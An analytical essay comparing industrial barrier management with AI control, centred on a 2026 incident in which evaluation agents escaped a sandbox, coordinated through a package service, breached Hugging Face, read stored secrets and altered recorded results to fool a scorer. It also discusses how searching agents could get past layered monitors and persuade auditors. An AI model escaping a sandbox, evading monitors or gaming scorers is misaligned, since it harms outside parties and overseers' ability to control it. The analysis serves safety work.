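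The evidence that the rewards led to the July behaviour is indirect. OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". Rates that rise during training fit that explanation, but they could also rise because a more capable model finds more opportunities. Comparing the model with a version trained without those rewards would help separate the two explanations.

There is better evidence that the agents' restraint was weak by July. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew and found that over 90% quickly joined in. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some declined, and a few tried to stop others. If restraint counted as a barrier, it would have failed more than nine times in ten. That figure does not apply to the model in general, because most agents reached the board while looking for a way to cheat.

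### Three alerts

Detection worked on 27 June, when an alert came a day after agents had gained administrator access. Responders worked out that agents in an evaluation were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They knew this fourteen days before the intrusion, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI has not explained its employees' reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of it, and the omission matters most here. One possible explanation is that the alert resembled a false alarm, because agents taking a hacking test are expected to look like hackers. That would be close to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. Another is production pressure, since stopping would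 have meant losing time and results. A third is that the staff did not think they had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

Vaughan's explanation would be more convincing if staff had dismissed similar alerts before, and production pressure would be more convincing if they had discussed what they would lose by stopping. The published chronology isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

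The second alert, on 5 July, followed an outage. This time responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new workloads. They now had stronger evidence of a compromise, but the outage had also interrupted people's work, which the earlier activity had not. Disruption to work is also why NASA gave its parachutes more attention than its O-rings.

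According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or realise what it meant. But a team had seen such activity in late May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June. The warnings did not reach the decision makers, as happened with the sticking gauge at Buncefield.

The repairs closed the route that responders had found. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents then used flaws that nobody had known about. Repeating the same test more often would not have helped, as with any failure that a proof test can't detect.

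The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes later, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors, so the breach also exposed part of the system meant to detect breaches. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

Complete shutdown took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more saved version.

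OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it wrote "should have". The evidence better supports "should have". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that even after 20 July, the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. The next section discusses that interpretation.

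### Whether the missing safeguards would have worked

OpenAI says the safeguards on its products would have flagged the agents' actions. It tested three kinds of safeguard after the incident, and some of the results support this claim better than others.

The classifiers would have flagged the agents' answers in the high-risk evaluation as unsafe, because the evaluation asks for attacks. Even an agent that took it honestly would produce unsafe answers. Leaving the classifiers on would have prevented OpenAI from measuring what it wanted to measure, and would not have kept the test within bounds.

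The second safeguard is the set of instructions and software that surrounds a model in a product. In preliminary experiments, using it instead of the simpler research version could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect for a cheap measure, but the number of agents was also large. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 100 chance of compromising a system. Some are virtually certain to do it. If the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least one succeeds is still

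1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

In this incident, one agent's success could also help all the others.

The third safeguard is automatic review, in which another model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI found that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. How much protection this gives depends on what happens after a flag. If a run contains ten dangerous actions and the reviewer has an independent 70% chance of catching each, it will almost certainly catch at least one. Ending the run at the first flag would then stop nearly every such agent, though perhaps after its first harmful action. Blocking only the flagged actions would let about three through. In OpenAI's products, the system either blocks an action or asks the user to confirm it, but an evaluation with thousands of agents has no user waiting to answer.

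Another problem with testing a reviewer on recordings is that the recorded agents had not been blocked, so the test can't show what they would have tried after being blocked. Some would probably have tried something else, since these agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has deployed since the incident would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The investigators' findings make this plausible. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were interested in disguising the record of their actions, but apparently not their written reasoning, which was often explicit about what they were doing. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had altered the recorded results of some actions. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people. A monitor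 that reads only actions would still rely on a record that agents could partly change.

The claim also benefits from hindsight. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it succeeded on the July transcripts after being improved with lessons from the same incident. Its performance on a different kind of misbehaviour would be more informative.

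Even if the page had arrived as OpenAI says it would have, someone would still have had to act on it. Staff had already received one alert fourteen days before the intrusion and another six days before. A page that quoted an agent's reasoning might have persuaded them where an alert about network traffic had not. But the extra day would have made little difference without a rule requiring them to stop the run. OpenAI has since introduced such a rule for the most severe alerts.

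### The terms of the outside investigation

The METR and Redwood investigation cannot settle these questions because its scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. It also excluded the extent of the security compromise, the origin of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the nature of the test contributed.

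The investigation also covered a narrow period, formally 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore did not examine the sighting in May or the response on 19 July, and had little material on the decision of 27 June.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the main model, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack, to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them. The same flaw in GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have contributed to the attack and weakened the review of it.

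In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company that built the model also decided who would investigate and what they could see. They accept that there may have been legitimate reasons to limit the investigation, but argue that the company should not make such decisions.

To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate, and gave them transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators took no payment, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent, which seems fair for their questions about behaviour.

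Almost everything the public knows about the barriers still comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had brought it in. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was not part of their task. By contrast, the public inquiry after Piper Alpha and the federal board that investigated the Texas City refinery were both able to examine why the safeguards failed.

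In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Those documents might show why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June.

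## Whether the comparison holds for a hazard that can plan

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct access to the internet, but the agent got out through the package service. Gasoline stays behind a valve that holds, even if another valve nearby has rusted open. Process engineers developed their methods for hazards like gasoline, which do not look for another way out, so there is reason to doubt that the methods work for AI.

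The objection has three steps:

1. The arithmetic of barriers is valid only if demands arrive without regard to which barriers happen to be weak.
2. A capable AI system can look for a combination of weaknesses that lets it through.
3. Failure rates measured on ordinary demands therefore do not predict how often such a system would succeed.

A more sweeping criticism of Dung and Mai's application of reactor-style safety to AI is that AI safety should borrow only from fields that face an intelligent opponent. On this view, studying whether failures are correlated is pointless, because such an opponent can make normally unrelated failures happen together.

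### What a search does to the numbers

Three independent barriers that each fail on 1 demand in 10 let through 1 random demand in 1,000. If an agent tries 1,000 unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the agent can also tell which barrier stopped it, it can keep whatever beat the first barrier and vary the rest. It then needs about 10 attempts per barrier, or 30 in all, instead of the 1,000 that blind guessing takes on average. The rate of 1 in 10 may still be right for each barrier, but multiplying the three rates does not give the agent's chance of success.

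Terrorism analysts had a similar argument more than a decade ago. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists research their options before choosing one. The opposing view, which they quote, is that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, so attacks are not fundamentally different from equipment failures. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) report in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* that a committee of the US National Research Council had also found it problematic to assign probabilities to the actions of adversaries who adapt.

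The sceptics' best argument is that an adversary can use an analyst's estimate to make it wrong. Brown and Cox point out that the estimate can then be less accurate than a random guess. Suppose a company decides that an agent is most likely to escape through its sandbox, moves staff there from code review, and records the decision in a document the agent can read. An agent that wants to escape now has a reason to try code review instead, because fewer people are working on it.

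### How far each premise holds

The first premise is true of the formulas. The average λτ/2 depends on demands arriving at random, and layers of protection analysis multiplies rates in the way just described. But much of barrier management involves no arithmetic. If two safeguards share a password, or nobody has the authority to stop a run, that is a weakness whether the demand comes from a stuck gauge or a scheming model.

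How far the second premise holds depends on the system. The agents in July searched persistently and found flaws that nobody had known about, but they were much worse at avoiding notice. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call such agents "incompetent at hiding their traces" in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. There is far more evidence that agents can find flaws than that they can conceal the search. Some harm involves no search, as when Claude accidentally deleted computing jobs, and ordinary failure rates remain useful for accidents like that.

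The conclusion follows for rates measured on a fixed set of dangerous actions, but not for every measurement. If a skilled red team spends three weeks attacking a monitor and fails, the company has some evidence that the monitor can withstand attackers of similar skill and patience, but little evidence that it can withstand a more capable model.

The criticism of studying correlation is mistaken, because an opponent that needs three unrelated failures has to cause each one, while a shared cause may let it defeat all three barriers at once, as the package service did in July. The list of shared causes behind a beta factor is more useful against a planner because it is also a list of likely targets, although the factor itself, averaged over past accidents, is much less useful.

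### The attack on a refinery's safety system

Process plants have faced intelligent opponents too. Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, had a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that shut down the process when conditions become dangerous. In 2017, hackers infected it with malware that researchers later named Triton. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the hackers designed the malware to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared normal. The department charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, who has not been convicted.

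Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The hackers had got in by May through a badly configured firewall and used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant a week later, giving the hackers two more months. On 4 August, a check between redundant processors found a fault in the running code, and six controllers shut the plant down. The plant lost ten days of production but suffered no physical damage.

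The hackers benefited from weaknesses that a process engineer would recognise. *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks* (Mostia, 2018) lists engineering terminals shared between the safety system and the ordinary control system, which meant the two were not independent. Staff had also left controller key switches in the "program" position, and E&E News reports that the hackers could overwrite only the controllers left in that position. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the manufacturer advises using this position only while configuring a controller, and otherwise removing the key and locking it away.

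Triton therefore shows that common causes and forgotten bypasses matter against people who plan as well as against corrosion. It is weaker evidence that barriers are enough, because a shutdown that the hackers apparently caused by mistake exposed them. According to E&E News, the hackers also adapted when the security team began requiring login codes sent by text message, changing the phone numbers on some accounts so that they received the codes.

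An AI agent would also start from a better position than the hackers did. They had to work their way in from the internet, while a company gives its agents access to its systems so they can do their jobs. Stopping a refinery usually makes it safer, but stopping an agent does not bring back data it has already sent out.

### Cybersecurity barriers on Norwegian platforms

The Norwegian petroleum industry has begun to treat attacks as part of barrier management. *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements* (Øien, Jaatun and Thieme, 2025) describes two companies that have added cybersecurity to their existing systems in very different ways, and proposes a common nine-step method. In the first five steps, a company identifies which requirements in a cybersecurity standard describe barriers and selects the barriers its facility needs. In the last four, it sets performance requirements,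 adapts them to each part of the facility, and checks that it meets both these and its other cybersecurity requirements.

The method follows the Norwegian regulator's distinctions. Checking that a device is free of malware before use is part of normal operation. Software that detects malware and stops it from running is a barrier, and tests of that software support the barrier. Øien and colleagues classify 34 of the 87 requirements in one part of the standard as related to barriers.

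They also give a simplified example of a performance check. The target is for 90% of daily backups to work, and staff test ten from the last two weeks. Up to one failure counts as green, two to four as yellow, and five or more as red. This check shows whether backups are failing on their own, but an intruder who reaches the backup server can delete all ten the day after a green result.

Such checks would have helped at Petro Rabigh, where somebody needed to notice the key switch. They do not show whether a barrier in good condition would withstand an opponent who studies it. The method also relies on the chosen standard to include every barrier the facility needs. A company could start from attack scenarios instead, but, as Øien and colleagues acknowledge, it would then need a complete set of them.

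### Searching while someone is watching

Layers can still work against an agent that searches, provided that somebody responds to its failed attempts. Suppose each attempt on a barrier succeeds with probability *s*, and each blocked attempt leads the company to stop the agent with probability *d*. The chance that the agent gets past the barrier before anyone stops it is:

*s* / (*s* + *d*(1 − *s*))

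If *s* is 0.1 and the agent can work on one barrier at a time, its chance of getting past all of them is as follows.

| Chance that a blocked attempt leads to a stop | Three barriers | Six barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

The first row assumes the agent has unlimited time, so extra barriers only delay it. In the other rows, each barrier forces the agent to make more attempts, and each attempt may expose it. This works only if the barriers differ enough that the agent must search separately for a way past each one. If two monitors run on the same model, wording that gets past the first may also get past the second with no extra effort or risk of exposure.

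OpenAI's staff were close to the top row when they let the run continue after the 27 June alert. More barriers of the same quality would have helped less than a rule that such an alert stops the run.

The calculation does not cover an agent that can practise unobserved. If the agent and its monitor are copies of one model, the agent may be able to predict what the monitor will flag before making any visible attempt. Agents can also share what they learn, as they did on the message board. The first attempt the company sees might therefore succeed.

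### Separation that needs no failure rate

Engineers can sometimes build independence into a system without having to measure it. A hacker in another country, for example, cannot turn a mechanical key. An AI company can likewise keep the monitor's passwords on machines the agent cannot reach, and run the stop command through equipment the agent cannot alter. If the agent really has no way through these barriers, it will fail however many times it tries.

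It is hard to be sure that separation leaves an agent no route out. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents then escaped. Separation also can't block access that the agent needs for its job, and people can undo it. Petro Rabigh had the key switch, but somebody left it in the wrong position. A capable agent might persuade somebody to do the same.

### Without stable failure statistics

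Another objection is that, even if an AI system never plans anything, the failure rate of its safeguards may be hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from years of records on similar valves. AI companies replace their models within months, and the most serious demands on their safeguards are rare, so a model may be gone before anyone has collected enough data.

To show with 95% confidence that a barrier fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 demands without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. It can easily generate 3,000 artificial tests, but the result applies only to demands like those in the tests. Nobody has records of 3,000 serious attempts by a model to escape human control, and the figure would be of limited use by the time such records existed.

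There is a contrast with process plants, but it is smaller than it looks. SINTEF's estimates of the beta factor for shutdown valves varied widely between facilities, even with years of records. Minor demands on AI safeguards are also common, as the agents showed when they probed the sandbox in July.

Records of small incidents are useful if large incidents develop from similar behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan think the evidence supports this. They note that the behaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. But an agent that planned ahead and behaved well until it expected to succeed would leave no small incidents to learn from.

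Whether the missing statistics matter depends on what the company is trying to find out.

| Question | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Is the total risk low enough to accept? | Reliable rates for demands and for joint failures of the barriers |
| How much does another layer reduce the risk? | The rate at which it catches what the other layers miss |
| Which of two monitors suits this model better? | A comparison on the same cases, repeated for each new model |
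| Can staff stop the agent in time? | Timed drills |
| Does one service or password connect two barriers? | A map of what each barrier depends on |
| Is the barrier switched on? | A check today |

Only the first two rows call for statistics that AI companies lack, and a company can answer the second for a particular set of tests. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which applies a qualitative method to an AI company, Mylius (2025) argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate tool when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Expert judgement is a reasonable way to find gaps, but without numbers it is much easier to show that a set of barriers is inadequate than to show that it is good enough. A company that has closed every gap it knows about still can't say how likely AI loss of control is.

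### Accidents in which no barrier fails

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 programs with John Knight, makes a more basic complaint about barriers in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She argues that bow-ties and similar tools treat an accident as a chain of failures that a barrier can interrupt, but more and more accidents come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. Software is a major reason. It rarely breaks, but it can follow its instructions exactly in a situation where doing so is dangerous.

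Leveson's main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst, and warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests.

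The two did react, and gas built up. An automatic system then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The operators, who had no training in startups and thought the reactor was warming too slowly, added more heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. In terms of the Swiss cheese model, one slice, the automatic system, had blocked the gas's way out. Leveson stresses that the protective devices worked as designed until the vessels themselves gave way.

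The relief devices were too small for a runaway reaction, so a defender of bow-ties could argue that they were not effective barriers against it. But an engineer would have discovered this only by drawing the reaction as a threat, and everyone thought the reaction was impossible. A bow-tie also gives each barrier its own place on a line, so drawing one does not naturally lead anyone to ask whether one barrier can disable another.

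Leveson's alternative treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole department, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller decides what to do from its picture of the process, and that picture may be wrong. The method for finding dangers in such a system is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps:

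1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen, including causes such as poor feedback, mistaken beliefs and conflicting goals.

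The method does not need failure probabilities, so it can be used despite the lack of statistics. Leveson adds that it covers deliberate harm as well as accidents. It still depends on analysts thinking of the relevant scenario, and a capable opponent may think of one they missed.

Leveson's best evidence for STPA is a comparison at a fertiliser plant. A team of experts had examined the design with HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations such as too little flow. They made 436 recommendations but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, used STPA and found the flaw with less than half the people and time. The comparison covers only one plant, and it was with HAZOP rather than a bow-tie. Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, says scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

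### STPA applied to AI loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used the method to build a table of ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They emphasise that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. They expect timing to be especially difficult because people and AI systems work at very different speeds. In one of their scenarios, an AI system obeys a stop command only when the command does not interfere with its own goals.

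Barrett and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which people control a process that includes AI. They leave out groups of AI agents, so the table wouldn't cover the agents that coordinated the July attack. They also don't try to solve alignment, and they leave open whether the approach would work for systems far more capable than people.

Mylius gives a clearer example of a danger that a list of barriers can miss. An AI company uses an agent for research, and the agent might send secret code to outsiders. The diagram includes the security team's command to shut the agent down. In step 3, the analyst considers whether this command could come too late, and in step 4 looks for reasons. In the resulting scenario, the team detects an attempt to send out code but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish an important project. The team believes that extra monitoring will be enough,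 and lacks the authority to overrule the research managers.

A list of this company's safeguards could include a monitor and a shutdown system that both work perfectly, but someone still has to decide to shut down when the monitor raises an alarm, and the danger lies in that decision. Mylius published this scenario in September 2025, nine months before OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue. Competitive pressure may not have been the cause in that case, but STPA would have prompted someone to ask beforehand what could delay the order to stop.

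In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious code. Mylius attributes this partly to the auditor's susceptibility and partly to a channel that lets the agent send persuasive text. Mylius also points out that the company never rotates its auditors, so the agent has time to build a relationship with one of them.

A careful barrier analysis could also reveal these problems if it treated the people who make decisions as part of the barrier, as the Norwegian guidance requires. Mylius does not claim that only STPA can reveal them. An organization can use both methods, STPA to look for dangerous decisions and interactions, and barrier management to give each safeguard an owner and a test.

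### Weak security or failed alignment

People who accept the facts about the 2026 incidents still disagree about what went wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, cybersecurity practitioners largely blame AI companies for neglecting basic precautions. If they are right, barrier management applies to AI with few changes. A bypass, a shared service, a missing monitor and an unclear rule about stopping all have counterparts in industrial accidents, and companies can correct them in familiar ways.

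The AI safety community has largely seen a failure of alignment, and expects agents to learn to reason covertly and incidents to become more common and more damaging as capabilities grow. If this view is right, a company that only repairs its barriers, like a depot that mends its alarms and pumps faster every year, can delay an accident but also has to make the hazard itself less dangerous. Test results from one generation of models may also be poor predictors of how the next will behave.

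Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and they believe known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they do not think decades-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want more research on controlling agents, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and organisational changes to make companies adopt those tools. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

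*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, presented AI as a tool that people could keep under control without drastic policy interventions. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and gave too little attention to dangers during development and testing.

Their case for control is strongest where companies have neglected cheap, well-known measures, as OpenAI had, and weakens once those measures are in place. The two kinds of spending are also harder to separate than their comparison suggests, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on training that keeps the reasoning informative. Their claim that known methods would have prevented the incident goes somewhat beyond the published evidence, since OpenAI's tests on recordings could not show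 how the agents would have reacted to being blocked.

Future incidents could help settle the disagreement. The security reading will look better if companies install the known measures and their own monitors then catch agents early. The alignment reading will look stronger if outsiders keep discovering the intrusions first, even at companies whose barriers were switched on and recently tested.

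## Barrier-management practices and their AI counterparts

Unless someone kept records, an outsider can't judge whether a company's barriers were switched on and recently tested. Process plants have routines for keeping such records and acting on them, and AI companies have begun to adopt similar routines, mostly since July 2026. The evidence for these routines comes largely from accidents at plants that neglected them, so it shows what can go wrong without them but not how much they reduce risk.

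### Registers with owners and requirements

A barrier register records what each of a plant's barriers must do, who is responsible for it and how staff check it. Hauge and Øien recommend that oil companies divide a platform into areas, identify the accidents that could happen in each, and then list each area's barrier elements with their requirements and tests. Before approving a repair, a supervisor can check a panel that shows which barriers are impaired that day. Other tools track the barriers' slow decay, and auditors review long-term performance every few years.

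The nearest equivalents to a barrier register at AI companies are safety frameworks and risk reports. Anthropic's April risk update contained much of what a register needs, including which activity its monitors covered, how many flagged cases researchers read each week, and test results. But it described the barriers at one point in time, and an engineer about to change a log format needs to know which barriers currently depend on that format.

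Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of some models. These reviews examine a written argument that the risk is acceptable. xAI's August 2025 framework proposed a named owner for each major danger, including loss of control. It also set a limit that a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty, which is a requirement for the hazard rather than for any barrier around it.

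OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* matches the company's practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so an auditor would have to ask which definition a given safeguard is meant to satisfy. None of these companies' frameworks lists each barrier with its owner, requirement and latest test result, though the companies may keep such lists privately.

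### A register entry for a reasoning monitor

In the earlier example of the company whose agent fixes software bugs, the register might describe the monitor that reads the agent's reasoning as follows (the figures are invented).

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Hold any action that the agent's reasoning shows to be outside its limits, and page the on-call engineer |
| Coverage | Every run in which the agent has tools, including training and evaluations |
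| Performance requirement | Catch at least 90% of serious cases; page within one minute; keep the action on hold until a person decides, and end the run if nobody has decided after 30 minutes |
| Test | 61 fresh cases from the current model, with at most two misses, before any change to the agent, monitor, tools or log format goes live; an unannounced drill of the whole chain every month |
| Known dependencies | Written reasoning that reflects what the agent does; the log service; the on-call rota; a monitor model from the same family as the agent |
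| Bypass rule | The head of security approves, for at most 24 hours; the agent loses network access and permission to change code; the monitor switches back on automatically |
| Owner | A named engineer and deputy, neither of whom answers for the agent's release date |
| Status | Date and result of the last test; changes since then |

The requirement determines the number of test cases. A monitor that missed 10% of such cases would miss two or fewer out of 61 only about 5% of the time, so a pass gives 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90%. To pass reliably, a monitor has to be clearly better than that. One that catches 98% of cases passes 88% of the time, but one that catches 95% passes only 41% of the time. Engineers will be tempted to rerun a failed test until the monitor passes, as the Norwegian crews did when they operated slow valves repeatedly, and a pass obtained that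 way is weak evidence that the monitor meets the requirement.

The 30-minute limit is acceptable only because the action stays on hold in the meantime.

Listing dependencies helps engineers find common causes of failure. If several entries list the log service, it should have its own entry and owner. OpenAI's package service would have appeared under both isolation from the internet and separation between agents, if someone had recognised the dependency.

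### Bypass logs

When a technician has to disable a gas detector, someone outside the maintenance crew should approve the bypass, record when it must end, and arrange a compensating measure, such as a colleague standing by with a portable detector. Hauge and Øien list logging and controlling such bypasses among the routine tasks of running a platform. On Piper Alpha, nobody told the oncoming crew at the shift change that a relief valve was missing.

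An evaluation without classifiers is a similar bypass, and the plan OpenAI published in August provides compensating measures. High-risk code must run in a sandbox with its own virtual machine. The sandbox must have no direct or indirect internet access except through a restricted service that supplies stored copies of pages. Two separate layers isolate it from the network, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster. Other controls are meant to stop an agent from changing its own network limits. The plan does not specify who must approve an evaluation without classifiers, or when that approval ends.

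A bypass log also won't show barriers that were never in place, such as the reasoning monitors in July. A company has to compare each workload with its register to find such gaps.

### Testing after changes

In 1974, a chemical works at Flixborough in England removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and connected its neighbours with a temporary pipe. Nobody with the right training had checked the design. The pipe failed two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. Plants now commonly use change control to prevent such mistakes, though Buncefield's operator skipped it when replacing the switch.

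OpenAI's technical report also warns that security gaps often arise from several changes, made over days or weeks, that seem unrelated to security. OpenAI's main remedy is to have its own models continuously attack its research systems. It is also adding automated probes to check that controls respond, and decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. Continuous testing can reveal the effects of a change that nobody reported, which a plant's review procedure cannot do. In August, however, OpenAI was still developing much of this testing.

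The two layers of network isolation need separate tests. If a test agent tries to reach the internet and fails, at least one layer works, but the other may have been open for months. An engineer has to disable each layer in turn on a copy of the system and check that the other still blocks access.

In October, after OpenAI had announced its plan, two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

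### Authority to stop work

At many plants, any worker may stop a job that looks dangerous. In Norway, safety delegates elected by the workforce have a legal right to halt work that puts lives in immediate danger. This right matters most when stopping is expensive. While Piper Alpha burned, the neighbouring platform Claymore kept pumping oil into their shared pipeline for about an hour because its manager was reluctant to shut down production.

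OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

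The rule could have helped on 19 July. If the 12:03 alert had counted as severe, the two half-hours would have ended at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read 956 stored secrets. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because responders could have dismissed an alert from a hacking test as a false alarm. It needs to state that activity outside the sandbox is never a false alarm, whatever the task.

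A fast agent can also do serious damage in an hour. OpenAI is working on systems to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and wants shutdown to eventually be fully automatic in severe cases.

The plan includes deciding who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, only two days after finding the compromise. Paged responders can already end an experiment, but other employees who notice something are supposed to have it escalated, which is weaker than a right to stop work. The team that saw an agent using the message board in late May would still have needed somebody else to act.

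OpenAI's managers have used their own authority to stop work. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing an internal deployment while it built new safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August.

### Indicators of barrier health

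The Texas City refinery's low injury rate had hidden the poor state of its equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore recommended a standard for measuring process safety separately from injuries, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) published one in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. The table below lists its four tiers, with proposed equivalents for AI agents in the right-hand column.

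| Tier | Process plant | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation or a costly fire, or one above a set quantity | An agent seriously harms outsiders, or its operators cannot promptly stop it |
| 2 | A smaller release | An agent completes an action outside its limits, with little harm |
| 3 | A demand on a safety system, or operation outside safe limits | A barrier blocks an attempt, or fails a test |
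| 4 | Weak safety management, such as overdue inspections or unfinished repairs | Unmonitored activity, slow decisions, overdue tests, expired bypasses |

Companies can compare their rates of Tier 1 and 2 events, usually expressed per 200,000 hours worked. AI companies would need a different denominator, perhaps a million hours of agent activity, because a company that doubles its use of agents would otherwise look twice as dangerous. Tiers 3 and 4 give earlier warning but depend more on local definitions, so plants use them mainly to track their own performance.

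Norway collects some of this information through a yearly national survey called RNNP. Oil and gas companies report how often they tested certain barrier elements, such as gas detectors and shutdown valves, and how many of those tests failed. In the surveys of the 2010s, detectors typically failed fewer than 1% of tests, and several types of valve failed roughly 2%. If 2% of valves fail a yearly test, λτ in the test-interval formula is 0.02, and the average probability of failure on demand is about 1%. Operators can compare a platform's failure rates with those of the rest of the industry. AI companies cannot make this comparison for their monitors because they do not publish results for a common set of tests.

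Three Tier 4 indicators would be easy to collect: the share of agent activity that monitors cover, the time from an alert to a decision, and the number and age of open bypasses. All of them can be misleading. OpenAI says that before July its reasoning monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents. A company-wide average could have looked good even though coverage of the evaluations in the incident was zero, so companies should report coverage separately for each type of work.

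The time from alert to decision could also have looked good on 27 June, when staff decided that the run didn't need to stop, so it should appear alongside the number of decisions that later proved wrong. Staff can lower the count of open bypasses by not recording them. The number of blocked attempts is the hardest to interpret, since a fall may mean that agents behave better or that the monitor has stopped detecting bad actions. Planting known bad actions among ordinary traffic, as Anthropic did with five transcripts, helps show which explanation is right.

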